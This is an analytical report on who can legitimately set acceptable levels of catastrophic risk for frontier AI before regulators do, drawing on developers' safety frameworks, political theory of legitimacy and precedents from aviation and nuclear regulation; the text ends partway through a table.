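# Who can legitimately set AI risk tolerances before regulators do? Citizens' assemblies, public consultation, experts, auditors and industry bodies

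## What is an AI risk tolerance, and who sets it now?

An AI risk tolerance is the highest level of risk, in likelihood and severity of harm, that whoever makes decisions about an AI system will accept. The idea comes from older industries. In AI it matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a model might help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or it might escape human control. Each time a developer releases one, it accepts some chance of a catastrophe, whether or not it has tried to estimate that chance.

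Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have published numerical limits on risk for decades. As of December 2026, no public authority has done the same for frontier AI, so the developers decide how much risk is acceptable on behalf of many people who have no part in the decision. Others might have a better claim to make it: public consultations, citizens' assemblies (whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population), panels of independent experts, outside auditors, or industry associations. How good a claim each has depends a lot on what exactly is being decided.

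### One limit written three ways

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at biology. Researchers will use it to design medicines, and somebody may use it to make a pathogen. The managers set their risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept for the sake of the medicines, at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model makes possible an attack killing a thousand people or more.

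A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a test for decisions. Before release, staff estimate how much the model would add to the yearly probability of such an attack. If the estimate is above 1 in 10,000, they delay the release until safeguards have brought it down to that level. Writing the test requires choices that the tolerance left open, such as which harms count and over what period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a twelve-month window would suit company planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

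Nobody can estimate such a probability well. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers. Developers therefore rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards or a halt. The invented developer might give novices a laboratory exercise and commit to adding safeguards before release if novices using the model get 80% of the steps right.

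That rule implies a probability without stating one. Suppose twenty groups a year make a serious attempt at an attack. Suppose a model on which novices score 50% raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 200,000, and one on which they score just under 80% raises it by 1 in 20,000. Across all twenty groups, the first model adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year and the second about 1 in 1,000. The second model is still below the 80% threshold, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards and accepts ten times the risk its managers had in mind. A model just over the threshold could be safer, because if the extra safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, the added risk would fall to about 1 in 10,000. If the number of groups doubles, the same rule permits twice the risk.

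So whoever picks 80% rather than 50% has picked a risk tolerance, perhaps without noticing. Koessler and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly and in the opposite order. They say a developer should first write down a risk threshold, then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would cross the threshold. In 2024 they observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave much less attention to how likely it was to do so.

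### How likely, and how much is too much

The figures of twenty groups and 1 in 20,000 are factual claims that may be badly wrong, but evidence could correct them. The managers' figure of 1 in 10,000 is the level of danger they are willing to impose on people in return for a benefit, so no experiment on the model could show that it should have been 1 in 100,000.

Koessler and colleagues divide this value question into three trade-offs. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits that differ in kind, here deaths against medicines. The second is whether the limit should loosen when safeguards are expensive. The third is how to handle uncertainty, which is the easiest to mistake for a technical matter. Suppose the estimates for the biology model run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A developer that acts on a low estimate releases the model, and one that acts on the highest holds it back.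 They have the same evidence but disagree about whether it is worse to withhold a useful tool or to release a dangerous one.

The two questions overlap somewhat, because an estimate can contain value choices, such as which baseline to use. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the risk this model adds looks small, and a developer that counts only added risk may feel free to go ahead. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Somebody will need to settle a few such choices before an expert can supply "only the facts".

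Still, most of what follows depends on this distinction. A developer's biologists may know better than anyone what their model can do, but that gives them no more right to decide what risk a drug is worth than a patient waiting for it, or a person on another continent who will never use the model. Legitimacy is the right to make such a decision for others.

### What the developers have decided

Developers set out their answers in safety frameworks, which are published policies that say what dangers a company tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the stated aim is now that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the point of view of the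 world at large.

For each capability threshold, the new version lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The risk tolerance here depends on what "significantly" means, which the company's staff decide. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument about strategy, but it also means that the risk the company will accept now depends in part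 on what its competitors do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its findings in similar language. It argues, among other things, that expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) is "low", and that severe and pervasive misalignment missed by testing is "very unlikely". A reader can follow the arguments for these claims and still not know whether the risk is low enough, or whose standard to judge it by.

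Anthropic is, if anything, more forthcoming than most developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. Their assessment, released in December 2025 and later revised, covers frameworks from 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. A score of 0% means that a document does not mention the matter, and 10% means that it barely does.

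| Developer | Framework overall | Tolerance described in words | Tolerance with a probability | Consulting the public or regulators on the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
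| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column bears most on legitimacy. Its only positive score is Google DeepMind's 10%, for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information that companies share in industry forums. That score is generous, because neither source is the public or a regulator. The column on probabilities is nearly as empty. OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept, so neither had fully specified a risk tolerance.

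These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a company that had consulted people but left it out of its framework would still get zero. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. But these limits do little to explain the low scores in the last column, because a framework is where a company explains how it decides what risk to accept, and a company that had asked the public would have had strong reason to mention it there.

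Company leaders have been franker about the trade-off in public. In an interview with Politico in October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, explained how the company's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI believes the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He meant hacks, scams and misuse, and would not give up the benefits for a promise that none of these would happen. The headlines left out the rest of his answer, which was to accept risks that are bounded and understood, "but don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he counted a serious loss of control to AI among the risks to rule out.

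This is a fairly ordinary risk tolerance with two tiers, but it doesn't set a level. A powerful model carries some probability of catastrophe, so refusing catastrophic risk has to mean keeping that probability under some figure, and neither account of the interview contains one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants much stricter regulation than Altman does, but he gives no figure either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". On 30 November, the day that essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company made this cautious decision on its own authority.

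### What the law settles in December 2026

Developers already face some legal requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must take measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

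On this account, both regimes regulate how a company manages risk but let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. California holds a developer to the standard it wrote itself. A vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer "significantly" to a number. The AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but that threshold only identifies which models deserve scrutiny and doesn't limit the danger they may pose.

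New York has a comparable law, the RAISE Act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists it, with the other two, among the laws for which company frameworks served as a foundation. This doesn't show whether the New York law sets a limit of its own, but it does suggest that what companies write for themselves can shape what legislators later require, so choices made in the interim may have lasting effects.

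In the United States, Congress had passed no law on AI when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in October, and the agreement AI executives signed at the White House in late September set voluntary standards. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what legislation might contain. His five principles include outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Some developers are already legally required to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, but no regulator has told them how much of it they may take. This report uses "before regulation exists" in that narrow sense.

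### Regulators by right, companies for now

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should fill this gap. Catastrophic harm from AI would fall largely on people outside the company that caused it, so a company weighing its own losses will tend to give that harm too little weight. Regulators have better incentives, as well as more legitimacy. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds themselves in the meantime.

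Their reasons for the second half are practical. Companies already make these decisions implicitly each time they train or release a model. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to see a risk estimate and then decide that it was always acceptable. It would also let a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately might permit far more of one than the other. They also want the debate over the level to start early, because society will find it hard to agree on one.

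They raise the most obvious objection themselves. A company that sets the limit and produces the estimate can adjust the estimate until it falls within the limit, and the arithmetic will give the result "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and have different people judge different steps of an attack. They also advise using risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, until the estimates improve. That is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it leaves a company free to overrule its own limit.

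A second difficulty, which better estimates would not remove, is that a company that publishes its risk tolerance tells people what risk it is imposing on them without asking whether they accept it. The argument for stating a tolerance is still convincing, because people can criticise a published 1 in 10,000 and notice if it becomes 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues end by calling for a discussion of what level of risk "we, as a society, are willing to accept", and they mention public consultation as one way to involve people in setting a threshold. They don't say who should convene that discussion while regulators have not, or why a developer should feel bound by the result.

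## What would make a choice of acceptable risk legitimate?

People can approve of a risk limit without having given anyone the right to set it. A developer that publishes a cautious figure may be praised for it, and the figure may even be right, but neither would explain why the developer was entitled to choose it. Political philosophers have mostly raised this problem about governments. More recently, they and scholars of regulation have raised it about unelected rule-makers such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and timber certification schemes. Their answers need some adjusting for AI, because a government gives people orders, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model exposes people to danger without ordering them to do anything.

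### Having the right to decide, and seeming to have it

So far, this section has used "legitimacy" in the normative sense, meaning that a decider has the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy means that people accept that it has this right, whether or not it does. The sociologist Max Weber wrote only about perceived legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought every system of authority rested on a belief, which might come from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legal rules. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is about the right itself, which an institution may lack no matter how many people believe it has it.

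The belief can have little to do with merit. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) describes three grounds on which people accept a regulator: they think it serves their interests, they think its goals or procedures are morally right, or they take it for granted as inevitable. A developer's customers might accept its safety framework because they want the product. Most other people might accept it because it has never occurred to them that anyone else could decide. According to the research Black reviews, this taken-for-granted acceptance is the hardest to shake.

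Still, a body without legal powers can't do much unless people accept its authority. State regulators can fall back on the law, but Black points out that private ones have to find another way to make firms change their behaviour. They need acceptance from the firms they want to govern and from the people they claim to act for. For a body setting a limit on AI risk, those groups are the developers and more or less everyone else, and if it loosens the limit to keep the developers' support, it may lose the public's.

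Approving of a rule is also different from accepting someone's authority to make it. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow a particular one even if it seems pointless. They call this a content-independent reason, and they think a legitimate institution gives people such reasons. Without them, a developer that complies with a risk limit only when it agrees is treating the limit as advice. These reasons matter most when a developer has a finished model and would like to release it despite a limit it thinks is too strict.

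### Input, output and the process in between

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two justifications in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that express the preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve those people's common interest by solving problems they couldn't solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient and open to consultation, and whether outsiders can see into it and hold the people running it responsible.

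Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, but their terms apply fairly well here. A citizens' assembly would mainly supply input, a panel of scientists would mainly improve the output, and an auditor would improve the process. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt 2019) argues that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that even the best process can't make up for a lack of either, while a bad process can discredit both. A developer that publishes its reasoning, invites comments and hires auditors has therefore improved how it makes the decision, but nobody has authorised it to make that decision.

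A body would struggle to earn the right to set the limit through good results, because those results would take too long to judge. Democracies do hand important decisions to unelected central banks and courts, and *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* reports Scharpf's view that much of this delegation is justified. But a central bank's results show up in the inflation figures within a few years. Suppose one AI developer accepts a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and another accepts 1 in 10,000. The reckless developer still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, against 99.9% for the careful one, so ten years without a catastrophe are little evidence that a developer is careful. Distinguishing the two by their records would take centuries, or a disaster. Legitimacy then depends more on process, which Schmidt thinks matters especially where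 results stay uncertain for a long time, and on whether anyone authorised the decision.

### Rule-makers with no government behind them

Buchanan and Keohane consider three simple standards of legitimacy for global institutions and reject all of them. Consent by states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democratic states is better, but a weak democracy has little real choice about joining the WTO, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy would address that neglect, but it would need political institutions and a shared public life that don't exist.

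Under their own standard, democratic states should give the institution continuing consent. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, its conduct must roughly match its professed goals and procedures, and no feasible alternative should offer much greater benefits. Outsiders can seldom check all this directly, so the institution must also give public reasons for its important decisions and release enough information for outsiders to contest them, including who may hold it to account and for what. If it keeps refusing, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer assumes a used car is faulty when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

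Private schemes have gone further and tried to govern without states. Forestry has had them since 1993. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, calls them non-state market-driven governance because they rely on the supply chain instead of the state to make companies comply. Buyers favour certified timber, so producers have a reason to seek certification. Koppell, Levin and Cashore (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, add that, unlike mere pledges, these schemes have procedures for including many interested parties and learning over time, and have somebody verify compliance.

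They also summarise the path to authority laid out in Bernstein and Cashore's *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (2007). A few firms join early, either because they already meet most of the standard or because campaigners have shamed them. To attract the rest, for whom compliance costs more, the scheme has to relax its standard. If it doesn't, industry associations may set up a less demanding rival, as happened in forestry. In the final stage, which a scheme may never reach, businesses and their critics both treat it as the proper place to settle disputes.

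This path suits timber certification better than catastrophic AI risk. A weakened forestry standard that covers most producers may still save a lot of forest. But if an AI body relaxes its limit until the least careful developer will sign, it may permit the risk it was set up to prevent, and one developer is enough to cause the harm. Market pressure also comes from the wrong people, because the customers who can refuse to buy from a developer share in the benefits of its models, while the victims of an engineered pathogen may never have bought anything from it.

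### When the risk is a catastrophe

John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consent, which may be express or tacit. Tacit consent is a doubtful idea even for states, where a resident who dislikes the laws can sometimes leave, and nobody can move out of range of a pandemic. Requiring express consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, and one refusal would deny a new medicine to every patient willing to take the chance. Consent from every individual therefore can't be the requirement for AI, or for most other things people do near one another.

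Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposes a standard that keeps what is right about requiring consent without giving each person a veto. On this standard, everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but the right can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic plausibly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. Showing that total benefits exceed total risks would not be enough, because one group could take the benefits while another bears the danger. A developer that points to the thousands of lives its drugs will save would still have to justify the risk to people who will never be able to afford those drugs.

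Hansson's word "system" also matters because risks from separate developers add up. If ten developers each accept an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, together they impose a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. No company can settle whether that total is fair just by setting its own limit.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* reports that nobody has found a credible way to derive how small a risk must be before people's rights no longer count against it, and that it is implausible to draw a cut-off without regard to the benefits. Take the invented developer from the previous section, with its tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the attack would kill a thousand people, the yearly risk to an average person is about 1 in 80 billion, which seems too small to complain about. If it would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of death from it is 1 in 10,000, and the expected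 toll is 800,000 lives a year. The right must start to count somewhere between these cases, but Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, says that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond philosophical sketches. Since philosophy can't supply the limit, somebody has to choose it, and so it matters a great deal who does.

One obvious answer is that the people at risk should have a say. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The main rival principle gives a say only to those subject to the decision, meaning those who have to obey it. For an AI risk limit, those people would be the developers, which seems backwards. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue on more general grounds that the rival principle has serious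 difficulties and works best as part of the all-affected principle.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whose interests are actually, probably or only possibly affected. Nobody can name the actual victims of a catastrophe before it happens, so for risk the answer almost has to be "possibly". The political philosopher Robert Goodin also reads the principle broadly. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but objects that it defeats the principle's purpose of marking out who belongs in the group that decides. That objection is fair for a local planning dispute but weaker for a danger to the whole world, where everyone does belong in the group. It is harder to dismiss the paper's other point, that if people get a say because they have interests at stake, it isn't obvious that everyone's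 say should be equal. Everyone might lose their life in an AI catastrophe, but the benefits of taking the risk are very unevenly spread.

The principle is hard to apply to future people because nobody can consult them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that present decisions don't affect people several generations away, so leaving them out does not breach the principle. A familiar argument for such views is that large decisions change which people are later born, so those people can't say that a different decision would have left them better off. Even if that is right, it shows only that they have no claim to a vote, not that the loss of every future generation would be unimportant. Today's children are a simpler case. They can't vote either, and they will live with a limit for longer than the adults who choose it.

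Prior consent normally matters somewhat less when people can be compensated for harm. A factory that floods a neighbour's field can pay for the crop, and the neighbour may end up no worse off. An AI developer can't compensate the dead, and a large enough attack would bankrupt it long before it had paid their families. Approval therefore has to come before the harm. For the same reason, Buchanan and Keohane's approach is less reassuring when applied to AI. They accept imperfect institutions partly because criticism can improve them over time, but this requires the institution and its critics to survive the mistakes.

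### Five tests

Later sections apply five tests to each source of a limit. The list is this report's own synthesis. None of the writers above proposes it, and someone else could reasonably draw up a different one.

1. Authorisation by those exposed. The people who bear the risk, or representatives they would recognise as theirs, have actually approved the limit or given someone the job of setting it. This covers input legitimacy and the all-affected principle.
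2. Independence from developers. The people choosing the limit don't gain when it is loose, and developers can't control them through appointments or money. Accountability alone won't secure this. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank was highly accountable for years, but to its biggest donors.
3. Competence. The decider understands the evidence well enough to know what a limit would allow in practice, and how far the estimates could be off.
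4. Public reasons open to revision. The decider explains its choice, releases the information that critics need, and has a way to change the limit when they turn out to be right.
5. Power to bind. A developer that wants to exceed the limit can't do so, or pays enough that it won't, and the same goes for its rivals.

Competence in judging risk includes recognizing that the analysis may be wrong, which specialists can fail to do. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a layperson, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 10, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, a hundred times the published estimate. It is therefore not irrational for the public to worry about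 the experts as well as the model.

A body can pass each test to a degree. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of their criteria on rights, benefits and integrity, and meets them more fully. That seems right here too, although Schmidt's argument suggests that a body can't make up for a lack of authorisation by explaining itself more carefully. Some of the tests also conflict. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, so a body that insists on strict independence may have to give up some competence.

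The largest thing this list leaves out is Hansson's demand for an equitable system. That demand is more about what the limit should be than who should set it, and a body that passed all five tests could still choose an unfair limit. Legitimacy is a lower bar than justice, and Buchanan and Keohane think it has to be, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

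### A strict limit that most people would endorse

Suppose the invented developer tightens its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million a year and publishes its reasons, but nobody outside the company takes part in the decision. Suppose also that a careful survey, if anyone ran one, would find that 80% of people approved.

The company does reasonably well on competence, though it lacks governments' intelligence on would-be attackers. It has given public reasons, but it passes the rest of that test only if critics have a way to get the limit changed. It fails on independence, because it earns more when the limit is looser. It has little power to bind anyone. Its rivals remain free to accept a hundred times the risk, and although California could fine the company for violating its own framework, the company can rewrite that framework, as Anthropic did between 2025 and 2026.

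The company might argue that it had authorisation because people would have said yes if asked. Hypothetical agreement sometimes justifies acting on another person's behalf. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely agree, because waiting for an answer could kill the patient. But the surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient without asking, even if that patient would agree. The public is like the conscious patient. A company can't consult eight billion people, but it can consult a fair sample of them, and it can usually delay a release long enough to do so.

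The imagined approval is also for the figure, not for the company. If the company went back to 1 in 10,000 next year, the 80% would not have given it permission. Their approval of one good decision doesn't establish who should make the next one, so it doesn't provide the content-independent reasons that Buchanan and Keohane describe.

The company's best defence probably comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement, whether or not they consent. If the company's staff really are better judges of danger than anyone else, perhaps others should defer to them. But Raz's account is about people who receive directives and can follow them. A careless rival might well do better by copying the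 strict company's limit, whereas the public bears the risk and has no directive to follow.

If legislators leave developers to set the level of risk and have never discussed it themselves, they have given at most nominal approval to the level a company chooses. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about officials. They think it inadequate to say that the public has consented in a general way to whatever officials do, because at some point the popular will has so little effect on the use of power that it is merely nominal.

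Hypothetical endorsement therefore doesn't count as authorisation, but it is evidence that the limit is a good one, which gives the company a reason to keep it. A company confident that most people would agree to the limit also risks little by asking them.

### Whether only a state can authorise the choice

On one long-standing view, no private body could pass the first test, however many people it asked. Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant both thought that political authority exists only once people have established a state. The argument can be applied to AI risk without their metaphysics. People will never agree on how much danger a medicine is worth, so some of them will have to live with a decision they opposed. A democracy gives them a reason to accept it, because they had an equal vote and can try again at the next election. A private panel can't give them that reason, even if its members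 are wise, and it can't enforce its decision. Scharpf observes that associations govern their members either by voluntary compliance or "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws when someone refuses. On this view, experts can still have a role if their authority comes ultimately from voters, as it does when an elected government appoints central bankers.

In Locke's account, individuals hold authority before any state exists and transfer it by consent. They could arguably transfer some of it to a body other than a state. But this would still require their consent, and no large part of humanity has authorized a company, a panel or an association to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

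A more damaging objection is that states fail the same test when a risk crosses borders. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for the policy. A limit on catastrophic risk set by the United States Congress would have the backing of a country with about 4% of the world's population, but everyone else would face the same danger. Fung and Gray describe people like this, whose interests are profoundly affected by a democracy they have no way to influence. A treaty between democracies would cover more people, though not those who live under dictatorships. The defensible claim is therefore that a democratic state can authorise a risk for its own citizens better than anyone else can, and that nobody can yet authorise it for everyone. The state still has a large advantage over a company, which cannot speak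 for any of the people at risk.

If nobody can get complete authorisation, the second-best matters more. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate even if it fails one or two of their criteria about rights, benefits and integrity, provided that there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be bad enough, and there is reason to believe it has the means and the will to correct its failings. By extension, a non-state body might have provisional legitimacy to set a risk limit while no regulator has set one. This goes beyond their argument, because they discuss the consent of democratic states separately and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, which are closer to the present state of AI.

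The conditions are more demanding than they look. A developer that decides alone can hardly say there is no alternative if it could hand the choice to an independent panel or put it to the public. A developer that lobbies against regulation has an even weaker case, because it helps create the lack of regulation it uses to justify deciding alone. A developer must also show that it is willing to make corrections, for instance by committing in advance to give way once a legitimate regulator acts. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Likewise, a company doesn't gain the right to decide just because nobody else is deciding.

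Provisional legitimacy probably also gives a body more right to tighten a limit than to loosen it. If an unauthorised panel holds back a model that later proves safe, a government can overrule it and most of the benefits will only be delayed, whereas no later authority can undo the harm if the panel lets through a model that causes a catastrophe. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because some patients who never authorised the panel will die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

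## How did other dangerous industries decide how much risk was acceptable?

In most dangerous industries, a public agency decides how much risk is too much. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They found that agencies commonly set the limit after weighing the risk against the technology's benefits, and that companies then have to show that their products meet it. Agencies often started late, though. The United States had no safety guidelines for federally owned dams until 1978, after several of its large dams had failed.

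Agencies set the risk limits in aviation and nuclear power partly by judgement, even though the limits look like the results of calculation.

### One in a billion flight hours

Designers of large airliners have to consider failure conditions, which are faults or combinations of faults that affect the whole aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains where this figure came from in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

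By one account, British regulators working out how to certify Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a collective total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours.

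The 10% and the 100 were convenient round numbers. The value judgement was in choosing the starting point, and accounts of that choice differ. According to the FAA, regulators took the existing accident rate and asked designers to do no worse. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aircraft safety, says systems-related accidents occurred about four times per 10 million hours and regulators chose a target of fewer than one to improve on that rate.

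Regulators never relied on the number alone. The British standard also said that no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure was. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Accident records can test these figures. If airlines fly 50 million hours in a year, a rate of one accident per 10 million hours means five accidents, and twenty would soon show that something was wrong. An AI limit meant to prevent a single global catastrophe could never be tested this way.

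Congress gave the FAA authority to set the minimum standards it finds necessary for safety. Outsiders have mostly helped apply the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that tightened the treatment of hidden faults, drew on the work of an advisory committee and of another group that spent about four years reconciling inconsistent recommendations from the committee's working groups. The FAA published the proposal for comment in 2022. Almost every organisation that replied asked for closer agreement with European rules, so that manufacturers would not have to meet two standards for one design, and the FAA largely obliged. The FAA's history of the one-in-a-billion figure mentions no consultation with passengers.

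### A tenth of one percent

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear power since 1954, but Congress left the regulator to work out what that meant. Nobody had a method for estimating the risk from a whole reactor until 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to spell out its safety philosophy, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

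The NRC's expert advisory committee proposed trial goals in 1980. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and set the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant at 10. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths. Most risk limits include a choice about how to weigh large accidents, but it is rarely this explicit.

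The nuclear industry offered rival proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that a reactor should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. It valued avoiding a given dose of radiation at a tenth of the figure the NRC later tried out. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research organisation, wanted to rely heavily on the owners' self-interest, since a serious accident would destroy a very expensive plant. He accepted that the NRC would still have to require containment buildings and remote sites, which protect the neighbours but not the plant. AI misuse looks much more like the risk to the neighbours, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is not damaged and its developer can go on selling it.

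The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It asked for public comments on a draft in 1982 and began testing a revised version in 1983. The goals it adopted in 1986 limit an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, a reactor may add a yearly risk of at most 1 in 2 million. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

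Many industry commenters wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The dispute was over how much extra danger is significant, which accident statistics could not settle. The industry could argue its case, but an agency with legal authority decided.

The goals influenced what the NRC did afterwards, but the policy was not a regulation (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The 1983 version also left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. A limit on AI risk would need to cover deliberate misuse, because that is one of the main risks it would be meant to limit.

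### Three bands in Britain

Britain debated its limits more publicly. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which sorts an individual's yearly risk of death into bands.

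| Yearly risk of death | HSE's judgement | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
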